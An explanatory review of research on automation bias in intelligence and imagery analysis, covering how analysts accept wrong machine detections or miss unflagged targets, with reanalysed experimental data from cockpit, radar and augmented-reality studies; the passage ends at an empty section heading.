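# Evidence on Automation Bias among Intelligence and Imagery Analysts

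## What machines give analysts and how errors of reliance are measured

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy and the other available evidence justify. For an intelligence analyst, that output may be a box around a possible vehicle in a satellite image, a label such as "fighter aircraft", a list of sites to look at first, or a page of finished prose. An analyst who relies on it too much can report something that is not there or miss something the software did not mark. Psychologists began to study the problem in the 1990s with simulated cockpits, and most of the basic vocabulary comes from that work rather than from the intelligence field.

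### Where machine output enters an analyst's work

Martin, writing under a pen name for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence in *AI and expertise* as a form of delegation. Decision-makers such as ministers and generals rely on others to observe what they cannot observe in person and to interpret what is collected. Imagery analysts do part of the observing. They examine pictures from satellites, aircraft and drones and report what is on the ground, where it is, and whether it has changed.

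Many imagery analysts in the United States work for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles imagery and mapping. Its director gave some unclassified examples of their work in a speech. NGA analysts at US Africa Command supplied data that led to the interception of a vessel fishing illegally off the Seychelles, and after flash floods in Kenya, the agency used commercial satellites to produce a picture of the damage as soon as the clouds cleared. Much of the work is more repetitive. Lopez reports in *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown* that NGA analysts may spend as much as half their time on activity they already know about, in places everyone is already watching.

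All-source analysts work at a later stage, using other people's reporting to judge what the evidence as a whole means. That reporting might include an imagery report on missile launchers, an intercepted conversation, or an account from a recruited source. Unlike imagery analysts, who can usually check a doubtful report against the image, all-source analysts often have only a description of the image from another person or from software.

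Machine output enters imagery work at the detection stage. In GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, describes how people label objects in images, the labels go into a model, and the model turns new images into detections that humans can use. Classification usually comes with detection. *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025) describes a contract under which the satellite company Maxar finds and classifies aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars for NGA within hours of taking the picture. Whitworth spoke of millions of detections a day, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI Whitworth Says* (2025). If there were two million a day and 1% were wrong, there would be 20,000 wrong detections daily.

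Because there are so many, software also ranks them and alerts analysts to what they should look at first. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes tip-offs to analysts and credits Maven, the Pentagon's main program for finding objects in imagery and video, with directing them to abnormal or significant activity in near real time. The agency also says Maven's models match or exceed human performance in detection, classification and tracking. It gives no hit rate or false alarm rate to support that claim, and without both, outsiders can't judge how much an analyst should trust the software's detections.

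Text is the newest kind of output. The CIA has used AI to write an intelligence report with no human involvement, perhaps for the first time, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI "co-workers" in all of its analytic platforms within two years. According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, they are meant to draft assessments, check findings and spot trends. An assistant that both drafts and checks takes on two steps where a human used to catch mistakes.

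NGA now labels some of its products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label includes a matrix that separates machine reading of the image from machine distribution of the result, according to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*. This helps all-source analysts, who otherwise could not tell whether a person had ever looked at the image.

### When an error is a bias

A cue is any mark, label, score or sentence by which a machine directs an analyst's attention or judgment. A commission error is accepting or acting on a wrong cue, such as confirming a machine's "launcher" label on a water tank. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the same distinction. It also describes a case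 of the opposite problem, in which distrust of the US Navy's Aegis air-defense system caused harm. Rejecting correct machine output is under-use, which the literature also calls "algorithm aversion" or "disuse", among other names.

All of these are outcomes that an experimenter who knows the truth can count. Automation bias is an explanation of those outcomes, and to identify it the experimenter also needs to know what else the analyst could see. Suppose a detector is right about 95 of every 100 vehicles it marks under thin cloud, and an analyst who can make out little through the cloud accepts a mark that is actually on a water tank. That is a commission error, but the analyst gave the mark about as much weight as it deserved. If the sky had been clear and the water tank plainly visible, accepting the same mark would be automation bias.

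Current definitions of automation bias leave readers to judge how much reliance is too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, like Kahn and colleagues, describes people who "overly" rely on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. Whether reliance is excessive depends on how often the machine is right and how good the contrary information is, and both are often unknown outside a laboratory.

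Complacency means monitoring a machine too little, such as by not opening the image behind an alert or not checking the unmarked half of a scene. It does no visible damage while the machine is right, so a unit can be complacent for months without a recorded error. Automation bias, by contrast, affects the judgment itself and can occur even in an analyst who did look.

### The cockpit experiment of 1999

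Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka set out the concept of automation bias in a 1996 book chapter. They proposed that people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching for information and weighing it. One objection was that operators also miss things without automation, so the machine might have nothing to do with their errors.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared how people performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the full numbers for an experiment of the same design and size. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took up most of their attention. They also had to respond to 100 events by pressing buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or a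 gauge went into the red. Half of the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was a scripted 1990s program with no machine learning. The researchers deliberately made it give no prompt on six events and a wrong directive on another six.

They also told the aided students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. A student who followed the aid when a gauge contradicted it therefore could not blame unclear evidence.

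The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that came without a prompt, or 41 percent. The unaided students missed 0.18 of the same events, or 3 percent. (Skitka's discussion section puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65 percent, but the means work out to 59 percent.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or about 65 percent. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

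The aid correctly notified the students of events 94 percent of the time, but on average they estimated that it did so about 81 percent of the time. They still followed its wrong directives. The students most likely to do so were those who felt that the aid made them more accurate and let them offload responsibility for the task.

The abstract of the published article reports that participants without the aid outperformed those with it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described the gap as a cause for alarm about cockpit design. The unaided group did do better on the events where the aid failed, but the aided group did better over all 100 events.

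| What the aid did | Events | Correct, with aid | Correct, without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| No prompt | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The "about 6" follows by subtraction from Skitka's totals; the other entries are her means or are calculated directly from them. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than those without it where the aid was right and about six fewer where it failed, a net gain of five. A student who always followed the aid would have scored 88, almost exactly the score of the aided group, which could also see all the other instruments.

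That balance depends on how often the machine fails. If students kept behaving the same way, and faults were split evenly between silence and wrong directives, the advantage would disappear once the aid failed on about 20 events in 100 instead of 12. This is a rough estimate, and people would probably trust an aid less if it failed that often. But it shows how a tool can improve average performance and still cause new errors, including on events that almost nobody would have got wrong alone.

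It is unclear how far these percentages apply to analysts, because the participants were students earning course credit who had only seconds to respond in a simplified cockpit. Later experiments, such as a 2007 study in the Israeli Air Force, were closer to analysts' work.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately. They found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias produces both omission and commission errors when decision aids are imperfect. They proposed that the two overlap because attention is central to both. In their account, a reliable aid draws attention away from the raw information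 and may leave too little to notice a contradiction. The 1999 experiment fits this account well because its joystick task ran continuously.

Attention can fail at different points. One person follows a wrong directive without checking the gauge. Another checks, sees the contradiction and decides that the machine is more likely to be right. A third looks at the gauge but does not take in the reading. All three make a commission error, but requiring analysts to open the original image before confirming a detection would help only the first person.

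### Sensitivity, criterion and rare targets

When the boxes a machine draws on an image change what an analyst reports, the analyst may have become better at telling vehicles from rocks, or just more willing to report vehicles. Signal detection theory separates these two effects using the hit rate (the share of real targets that the analyst reports) and the false alarm rate (the share of non-targets that the analyst reports as targets).

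d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. A proportion of one half becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 16 percent becomes about −1. The theory assumes that every image gives the observer some amount of evidence for a target, that real targets give more on average, and that the evidence from targets and from non-targets forms two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centers of the curves. The criterion, c, is the amount of evidence the observer requires before saying "target", measured from the midpoint between those centers. It is positive when the observer is cautious about saying "target" and negative when the observer says it readily.

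A study that reports only the hit rate cannot show whether machine aid improved an analyst's discrimination. Suppose an analyst finds 80 percent of targets with a 10 percent false alarm rate, which gives a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. With machine boxes on the screen, the same analyst finds 90 percent of targets, but the false alarm rate rises to 20 percent. The d′ is still 2.12 and c is now −0.22, so the analyst discriminates no better than before, and the extra hits come entirely from a greater willingness to report targets, which also produces the extra false alarms. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 10 percent, d′ would have risen to 2.56, which would mean the analyst was discriminating better.

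Neither formula includes prevalence, or how common real targets are in the material, which matters a great deal in wide-area search. In another invented case, an agency cuts a region into 10,000 image tiles, 20 of which contain a target. Its detector finds 90 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of the remaining tiles. The detector is excellent by the formulas, with a d′ of about 3.6.

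The system correctly flags 18 of the 20 tiles that contain targets. It also wrongly flags one percent of the other 9,980 tiles, or about 100, so the analyst receives about 118 flags. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 15 percent.

If the analyst accepts all 18 correct flags and 20 of the machine's 100 false ones, the result is 18 correct reports and 20 wrong ones, even though the analyst rejected 80 false flags. For correct reports to outnumber wrong ones, the analyst would have to accept fewer than 18 of the false flags while still accepting every correct one.

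Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The analyst above judged 9,978 of 10,000 tiles correctly, or 99.78 percent, while an analyst who reported nothing would score 99.80 percent.

If the region held 200 targets instead of 20, the same detector would produce 180 correct flags and 98 false ones, a precision of about 65 percent. An analyst with the same habits would file 180 correct reports and about 20 wrong ones. The same willingness to accept false flags therefore does far more harm when targets are rare. Experiments tend to use many targets, because with only 20 a single miss changes the hit rate by five points, so participants often work under easier conditions than they would in a real search.

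The roughly 9,880 unflagged tiles contain 2 targets, or about one per 4,900 tiles, compared with one per 500 before the detector ran. The absence of a flag is therefore evidence that a tile has no target. An analyst with an hour to spend who skips these tiles is making a sensible choice, but will still commit two omission errors. Whether that counts as automation bias depends on how much time the analyst had and how serious it is to miss a target.

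### What a study has to count

Researchers cannot attribute any of these errors to the machine without an unaided comparison group. If Skitka had tested only aided students, the 41 percent of events they missed might simply have been hard to see. The unaided group missed 3 percent, which rules out that explanation. The comparison is less direct for commission errors because unaided people receive no directive to follow, but researchers can still measure how often they make the same wrong judgment about the same item.

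To get a comparison, researchers can use a separate group or ask each person for a judgment before showing the machine's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, used the second method. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts 67 times made a first estimate on one side of a 25 percent threshold and then switched to the AI's side. In 29 of those cases, the AI was right and the switch corrected a mistaken estimate. In the other 38, the AI was wrong and the switch replaced a correct estimate, which gives an automation bias rate of about 7 percent (38 of 560).

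The before-and-after design shows which correct judgments people changed to wrong ones after seeing the machine's output. It may also make people more resistant to that output, because they have already committed to an answer. An imagery analyst who opens a scene with the boxes already drawn has no first estimate to defend, so the 7 percent figure could well understate the problem in that setting.

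The 7 percent rate for pathologists also can't be compared directly with the 65 percent rate for undergraduates in the cockpit study, because the two have different denominators. The pathology rate is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI gave good advice and no commission error was possible, while the cockpit rate is a share of wrong directives only. If a machine is seldom wrong, the first kind of rate will be low even when people follow the machine blindly.

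For that reason *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin that compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, counts automation bias only on trials where the AI's advice was wrong. It also counts only easy items. This strengthens the inference that the advice caused the error, since people could be expected to get most easy items right on their own, but it doesn't show how they handle hard items, where a wrong cue is harder to spot.

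Testing people only with wrong cues makes under-use look like good judgment. Someone who rejects everything the machine offers will never make a commission error, but will also discard its correct detections. A study therefore has to report both how often people accept correct cues and how often they accept wrong ones.

Even an accurate count of accepted wrong cues does not establish that people believed them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants annotated material with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. Some may have noticed the mistake but left it because of that effort. An analyst is in much the same position when confirming a cue takes one click and rejecting it requires a written reason.

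## Accepting wrong detections and classifications

When detection software mistakes a water tank for a missile launcher, the error does no harm until an analyst reports a launcher there. The software's box around the tank draws the analyst's eye to an object they might otherwise have ignored. It also lowers the amount of evidence the analyst demands, so they accept a blurred shape as a launcher. The error can then reach the report if the analyst doesn't check the shape against the image and other sources.

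Each step has a different measurable effect in an experiment. Time spent on the wrong object lengthens the search. When people require less evidence, their criterion, c, is lower. Careless checking leads people to accept a cue that plainly visible evidence contradicts, as Skitka's students did when they followed the aid instead of a working gauge.

Automated detections are hard to check in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) imagery. SAR works through cloud and darkness, but its images don't look much like photographs. A truck appears as a few bright returns, and a line of trees can also produce bright returns. Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, points out that when raw data are too difficult to interpret, operators can rely only on the machine's recommendation.

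Some wrong cues result from a design choice. Knocton's *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System* reports that designers typically give ATR software a low threshold for reporting a target, accepting many false alarms to reduce the risk of missing one. Other wrong cues come from scenes that the training images did not cover. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* (2024) reports that current target classifiers perform poorly on such scenes, and that imperfect aids can increase their users' false alarms and narrow their attention.

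### Radar analysts in the Israeli Air Force

The experiment closest to intelligence work is a 2007 study by Setter, Marciano and colleagues, *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*. They tested 12 expert SAR analysts from the Israeli Air Force using a simulated ATR. Each background image contained 10 to 18 added radar items, both targets and distractors, in arrangements based on common combat doctrine. The analysts clicked on every item they thought was a target.

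In three blocks of 12 images, red rectangles marked the items that the simulated ATR had designated. The ATR's precision was 80 percent in one block, 50 percent in another and 33 percent in the third, and the researchers told the analysts which level applied. Each analyst also worked through three blocks of mirror images of the same scenes, without rectangles. An analyst in the 80 percent block therefore knew that one rectangle in five was wrong, and the researchers knew roughly how that analyst performed on the same items without rectangles.

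The hit rates and false alarm rates below are the published group means. The d′ and c values are calculated from them using the formulas in the previous section.

| Precision of the aid | Hit rate, aided / unaided | False alarm rate, aided / unaided | d′, aided / unaided | c, aided / unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | .710 / .576 | .273 / .177 | 1.16 / 1.12 | 0.03 / 0.37 |
| 50% | .686 / .691 | .233 / .236 | 1.21 / 1.22 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
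| 33% | .524 / .659 | .208 / .258 | 0.87 / 1.06 | 0.38 / 0.12 |

With the most precise aid, the analysts found about 13 more of every 100 targets but also marked about 10 more of every 100 distractors. Their sensitivity barely changed, while their criterion dropped almost to zero, so the boxes mostly made them more willing to say "target". At 50 percent precision the boxes had almost no effect, and at 33 percent the analysts became more cautious than without the aid.

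Whether the shift at 80 percent is worthwhile depends on how common targets are. With equal numbers of targets and distractors, the analysts make 13 more correct marks and 10 more wrong ones. With ten distractors for every target, the same change in rates adds 96 wrong marks along with the 13 correct ones.

The effect of precision on the hit rate is clear even with 12 people (p below .001), but the effect on false alarms, which matters more for commission errors, is borderline (p about .05). Unaided performance also varied between blocks. The analysts found 58 percent of targets in the unaided block paired with the 80 percent aid and 66 to 69 percent in the other two, so Setter and colleagues analyzed the difference within each pair instead of comparing the aided blocks directly.

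The paper's d′ values differ from those in the table, perhaps because they are averages of individual analysts' scores. The paper reports d′ as 1.79 with the aid and 1.58 without it at 80 percent precision, and as 1.33 with the aid and 1.08 without it at 33 percent. Taken at face value, these figures mean that even an aid that was wrong two times out of three improved discrimination. But the paper lists both differences as negative, although it subtracts unaided from aided values for hits and false alarms. Either the subtraction was reversed for d′, or the aided and unaided d′ values were swapped. If they were swapped, the aid reduced sensitivity at both precision levels, which agrees with the group means at 33 percent but not at 80.

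On either reading, the researchers found no significant effect of precision on the change in d′ and concluded that the aid changed participants' criterion but not their ability. That is the most natural interpretation at 80 percent precision. It is less certain at 33 percent, where mean d′ fell by almost 0.2, because a test on 12 people could easily miss a real change of that size.

The study's main limitation is that it does not separate false alarms on boxed items from those on unboxed items, so the acceptance of wrong cues is an inference. In a hypothetical image with seven targets and seven distractors, where the machine boxes four targets and one distractor, the rise in false alarms from 17.7 to 27.3 percent would mean about two-thirds of an additional false alarm per image. The published figures fit two explanations. If the entire rise came from the boxed distractor, analysts accepted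 it about 85 percent of the time. If they had become less strict about everything on the screen, they accepted it about 27 percent of the time, like any other distractor.

In the same invented image, an analyst who accepted every box without looking, and judged the other items as well as the Israeli analysts did unaided, would find 82 percent of the targets and mark 29 percent of the distractors, for a d′ of about 1.45. This rough estimate assumes that boxed items are no easier or harder than the rest. The real analysts scored 1.16. The boxes increased their false alarms and gave them little of the possible improvement in telling targets from distractors. One possible reason is that many boxes fell on items that already looked like targets.

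So the result is hard to call automation bias in the strict sense, since an analyst who knows that a box is right four times in five should demand less evidence for a boxed item. Setter and colleagues regard the shift as useful. They argue that if an ATR gave a sound confidence level for each item, analysts would relax their criterion for the items most likely to be targets and find more targets without a matching rise in false alarms, but they did not test this.

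### When every box is wrong

An experiment at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio comes closer to measuring the effect of wrong boxes, because it separates images where the machine succeeded from those where it failed. See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), in *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, tested 12 volunteers. None were professional analysts or had used radar operationally, but nine had taken part in earlier SAR experiments.

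Every image showed three vehicles: a Scud missile launcher, a German truck chosen for the data collection because it resembled the launcher, and a communications van. Participants had to click on the launcher and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. They did this for 180 images with boxes and the same 180 without.

The boxes came from a real mid-1990s detector, which flagged clusters of pixels that differed statistically from the background. Its classifier was not available for the experiment, so the boxes carried no labels. Each aided image had four boxes. In two-thirds of these images, one box was on the launcher, and in the other third all four were on background, so only one box in six was on the target. Participants could switch the boxes off and could click anywhere.

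Overall, the aid made no difference to accuracy. Participants located the launcher in 79 percent of images both with and without the boxes. These overall figures average out large differences, shown here as the percentage of correct answers at three sites.

| Where the boxes were | Open field | Along a treeline | Among scattered trees | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 95 | 80 | 63 | 79 |
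| Background only | 100 | 61 | 51 | 71 |
| Launcher and similar truck | 95 | 91 | 53 | 80 |
| All three vehicles | 86 | 96 | 82 | 88 |

When every box was wrong, accuracy fell eight points below the unaided level. All of the loss came from the two cluttered sites. In the open field, where the vehicles stood out, the participants ignored four false boxes and never missed the launcher. This fits the idea that people check a cue well when the image is easy to read and rely on it when the image is hard to read.

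Response times suggest that the false boxes drew attention even when people rejected them. Correct answers took 8.3 seconds on average when all the boxes were wrong and 5.5 seconds without boxes. Among scattered trees, the figures were 14.5 and 8.6 seconds. This pattern would result if participants inspected the four boxed patches of woodland before searching the rest of the scene. The boxes did not make people more confident when all of them were wrong. Mean confidence was 3.9 with the boxes and 4.1 without, and the difference was not significant.

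The eight-point loss could partly reflect differences between the images. The unaided figures cover all 180 images, while the "background only" figures cover the 60 on which the detector had failed, and those 60 may also be harder for people. See and colleagues could have compared each group of images with the same images shown without boxes, but their report gives only the pooled baseline. They also had just 98 distinct scenes for the 180 presentations, so some scenes appeared more than once and a result for one site may depend on a handful of pictures.

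When the boxes marked both the launcher and the similar truck among scattered trees, accuracy was 53 percent, ten points lower than without boxes, even though one box was correct. Mean confidence was higher, at 4.3 compared with 3.1 without boxes. Harder images are a less likely explanation here, because they should lower confidence as well as accuracy. Many participants probably clicked on the truck, although the report does not show where the wrong clicks fell. For an analyst, this may be a more dangerous failure than four boxes on empty woodland, because the wrong box marks a real vehicle and the error is only in its type.

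See and colleagues counted higher confidence as a benefit of the aid, arguing that operators need to stay confident under difficult conditions. Confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4 across all images, but accuracy did not rise with it. Among scattered trees, confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 while accuracy went from 63 to 62 percent. For intelligence work, this looks more like a drawback, because an analyst who feels surer without being right more often has less reason to open a second image or ask a colleague.

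### How many false boxes people can tolerate

See and colleagues summarize several earlier experiments that tried to find the point at which false cues cancel the benefit of correct ones. In a 1986 simulation by Jauer and colleagues, crews using SAR without an aid designated the target correctly with a probability of .67. The probability was still .67 with an automatic screener that produced three false alarms per image, but it rose to .90 with one false alarm and .93 with none.

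Fulkerson's 1980 experiment, also with SAR, always cued the true target and added one, four or eight false cues. Observers were significantly faster and more accurate with one false cue than with no cues at all. Four and eight false cues gave no such significant improvement, although results with four did not differ significantly from results with one. Observers said that more than four false cues distracted them and that too few were disconcerting, and they were most comfortable with four.

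See's team concluded from these and other studies that an aid helps most when it finds at least 70 percent of targets and produces no more than four false alarms per image. This count is too simple, because their own data show that accuracy also varied with where the false alarms fell. In the two conditions in which the detector marked the target, a launcher, it also drew three false boxes. Accuracy was no better than without the aid when two of those boxes were on background, and nine points better when only one was. Participants may have taken boxes on vehicles as a sign that the detector was working, or they may have found the vehicle group faster.

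In 1991, Becker, Hayes and Gorman studied what users say they will accept by asking observers to rate 16 simulated ATR systems that drew symbols over infrared images. The observers gave all 16 some tactical value, but none scored above about 60 out of 100. The only two that scored above 50 found at least 70 percent of targets and produced no more than one false alarm per image. After giving their ratings, the observers could compare the machine's marks with the true target positions, which an analyst in the field can rarely do.

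### Wrong labels

With a wrong label, unlike a wrong box, there is usually something real at the spot, and the analyst only has to decide what it is. In American experiments on this around 1990, participants sorted infrared images of ships into seven classes while a simulated ATR suggested an answer.

As See and colleagues report, Weisgerber and Savage (1990) set the machine to be right 50, 70 or 90 percent of the time, and participants identified more ships with it than without it at every level. Kibbe and Weisgerber (1991) repeated the task and found a significant gain only at 70 and 90 percent. Adams (1991) tested accuracies of 60 and 90 percent and found the largest gain when the machine was highly accurate and the images were badly distorted.

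A label that is wrong half the time can still help, because there were seven classes and a guess would be right only about one time in seven. Average accuracy can therefore improve even when people make many commission errors. Suppose someone identifies 40 percent of ships unaided and then copies every label from a machine that is right half the time. Their accuracy rises by ten percentage points. But if the machine's errors are unrelated to theirs, then out of every 100 ships they now misidentify about 20 that they would have identified correctly alone. Overall accuracy, the measure that See's team compares across the ship studies, cannot reveal these errors.

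A list of candidates can help or hurt more than a single suggestion does. In a 1996 experiment by Entin, Entin and Serfaty, participants looked for targets among black silhouettes in a distorted scene. An automatic target recognition (ATR) system marked 90 percent of targets and either 10 or 40 percent of non-targets, and participants could ask it for more information about anything it had marked. One version showed the three closest matches in ranked order. Among the aided conditions, this version produced the best performance when the system marked 10 percent of non-targets and the worst when it marked 40 percent. A likely explanation is that a ranked list offers a plausible match for almost any shape, which gives people who ask about a false cue new reasons to believe it. Participants still detected targets better with the aid than without it in every condition.

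Those participants could check the machine's marks by calling up supporting information before deciding. Entin and Entin (1997), using the same apparatus, found that decisions took about 25 percent longer with the aid than without it. See and colleagues suggest that participants spent the extra time opening that information. But it came from the same machine that had made the mark, so consulting it is a weaker check than consulting another image or a report from another source.

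How the aid is presented can also change the number of wrong reports. In Spain's 2009 experiment, 115 participants at Old Dominion University in Virginia judged whether simulated SAR images contained a hidden target. They received advice from an imperfect aid, described as either an "expert" or a "novice" system, with a stated confidence of 25, 50 or 75 percent. Participants made more false alarms when the aid was described as an "expert" and when its stated confidence was higher. The aid's description and stated confidence affected trust, compliance and detection performance most when the image was poor.

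Like the American radar experiment with its open field and scattered trees, this suggests that people give more weight to the machine when the image gives them less information. That is sensible up to a point, but participants in Spain's study gave the machine too much weight in some conditions. He concluded that they adjusted their trust by rough analogy instead of working out what the confidence figures implied, and that their trust was inappropriate when the system's confidence was low.

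### Rejecting correct cues

The Israeli analysts' results at 33 percent precision show the opposite error. They found 52 percent of targets with the aid and 66 percent without it, but marked only five fewer distractors in every 100 when they had the aid. Because the two blocks used mirrored versions of the same scenes, the analysts could probably recognize most of the additional targets they missed with the aid. Having an untrustworthy aid on the screen seems to have made them miss those targets.

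Some of the lost targets may have had boxes, in which case the analysts rejected correct cues. But the analysts could have been right to distrust the boxes. If half the items in an image were targets and the boxes were right only a third of the time, a boxed item would be less likely than average to be a target, and it would make sense to demand more evidence for boxed items and less for the others. Setter and colleagues do not report the share of targets. However, adjusting well for unreliable boxes should at least have preserved sensitivity, and the group means suggest that sensitivity fell.

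Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people reject correct output. Spain describes the "cry-wolf effect", in which frequent false alarms lead people to disregard an alarm even when it is right. False alarms mainly make people less willing to act on a cue, whereas misses mainly make them less willing to rely on the machine when it gives no cue. He also describes a "perfect automation schema", proposed by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people expect a machine to make no errors. Its errors then stand out in memory, and people come to underestimate its accuracy.

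An experiment outside target recognition suggests how such distrust develops. Lee and Moray (1992) had participants run a simulated orange juice plant for 60 trials with a pump that occasionally malfunctioned. Trust fell in proportion to the size of the fault, and after severe faults it did not recover immediately. In later work, they found that trust alone did not predict whether people used the automatic controls, and that the difference between people's trust in the machine and their confidence in their own manual control was a better predictor.

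If that holds for image analysts, two analysts with the same opinion of a detector could treat the same box differently, whether or not the box is right. An analyst who doubts their own reading of radar would accept it, and a colleague confident in theirs would reject it.

The 2007 results suggest that a unit with a poor detector needs to do more than warn its analysts. The researchers told the analysts the truth about the 33 percent aid, and the analysts became more cautious, but they still found fewer targets than they did without an aid. Switching it off would have been better unless avoiding a few false reports mattered more than finding the targets.

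## Missing what the machine did not flag

When detection software boxes three of the four missile launchers in a scene, an analyst can miss the fourth in two ways. The boxes may hold the analyst's attention, so the analyst never looks at the fourth launcher. Or the analyst may look straight at it, see a doubtful shape, and decide that it can't be a launcher because the software would have marked it. Both are omission errors that leave the launcher out of the report, but they need different remedies. Making analysts search the unmarked areas does little for one who has already looked there and trusted the software's failure to mark anything.

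As the tile search in the first section showed, a missing flag is evidence of absence. For example, a detector might box 90 percent of launchers and 1 percent of other objects. If it doesn't box a shape that an analyst would otherwise give a 50 percent chance of being a launcher, the analyst should lower that estimate to about 9 percent.

That calculation assumes the detector had its usual chance of finding this launcher. If a camouflage net hides the launcher from the software, or the launcher is a new model absent from the training images, the detector will nearly always miss it, so the lack of a box should leave the estimate close to 50 percent. Analysts make a mistake when they apply the detector's average performance to an object it can't recognize, and they seldom know which objects those are.

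Eye tracking can help separate targets that observers never fixated from targets they fixated but still missed. Deza (2019) made this distinction in *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine Collaborative Search*, a study of people searching with cues from a neural network. Researchers need an unaided comparison here too. If observers look at a target equally often with and without the aid but report it less often with the aid, the missing mark has probably changed their judgment.

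Search times give a rougher test. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a standard model of unaided search:

ST = a + nT/2

Here ST is the average time to find a target, n is the number of non-target objects, T is the time needed to inspect and reject one of them, and a is the time needed to confirm a candidate and respond. The formula divides by two because the target turns up, on average, after half the objects have been inspected. A correct cue that points to one object cuts the time to a + T. But ruling out any other target means inspecting everything, which takes roughly a + nT. People who finish much sooner than that have left part of the scene unexamined. A long search is harder to interpret, because search time doesn't show where they looked.

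### Attention drawn to the cue

Psychologists call the narrowing of attention around a cue "attentional tunneling". Yeh, Wickens and Seagull studied helmet-mounted displays for the US Army and found that cues drew attention away from an unexpected target that mattered more than the cued ones (*Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, 1998).

In a follow-up experiment published in 2001, 16 military personnel piloted a simulated unmanned aircraft and searched for targets camouflaged in terrain. The display cued some of the targets, and the cues were correct either always or 75 percent of the time. Cueing helped participants find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable. Yeh's doctoral dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*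 (2000), describes the same pattern, in which people detected an unexpected target shown with a cued object more often when the cueing was only partly reliable.

This result suggests that improving a detector could make imagery analysts worse at noticing things it was not built to find. Software that boxes vehicles very accurately gives an analyst good reason to look at vehicles, but it will not box a new tunnel entrance nearby. The 2001 experiment is one of the few in this area with military participants, although a sample of 16 is too small to show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

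Warden and colleagues tested how far people search once a cue has given them an answer. The 56 participants, all psychology students, wore a headset that overlays graphics on the real world. Before each trial they studied a picture of an object made of toy blocks for five seconds, then looked for it among 48 similar objects around a room. They searched either without a cue or with one of three: an arrow pointing to the object, a small map showing its position, or an icon that kept its picture in view.

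For half the students, the cue was wrong on 17 percent of trials. On those trials, it indicated a look-alike, and the true target was not in the room. The correct response was to select a blue block that meant "not present". The experimenters had told these students that the cues might be wrong and that they could select this block.

Without any cue, accuracy was 65 percent. With the arrow, it was 89 percent when the cue was right and 13 percent when it was wrong. With the icon, it was 80 percent when the cue was right and 43 percent when it was wrong. (One sentence in the paper gives 57 percent correct for the icon, which appears to be the error rate.) Average response times on the wrong-cue trials suggest why the wrong arrow reduced accuracy so much.

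| Cue | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 11.3 seconds | 41.0 seconds |
| Map | 15.0 seconds | 38.3 seconds |
| Icon | 37.6 seconds | 52.1 seconds |

Warden and colleagues estimate that inspecting one object took roughly 0.4 seconds. Inspecting all 48 would therefore have taken about 19 seconds, not counting the time to confirm a choice. Students who got the answer wrong with the arrow took 11 seconds on average, so most of them can't have searched the whole room. Those who got it wrong with the icon took nearly 38 seconds, long enough for a full search, so they may well have looked at everything and still mistaken the look-alike for the target.

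The true target was absent from these trials, so choosing the look-alike was a commission error, and the results do not show how often people miss an uncued target that is present. But most students with an arrow stopped searching once they reached the object it pointed to, and someone who stops there will also miss any target in the part of the image they have not searched. Designers have tried to make cues that hold less of the viewer's attention. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), for example, used "soft highlighting", which grades the prominence of image regions by the classifier's confidence instead of drawing boxes.

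### When the machine leaves targets unmarked

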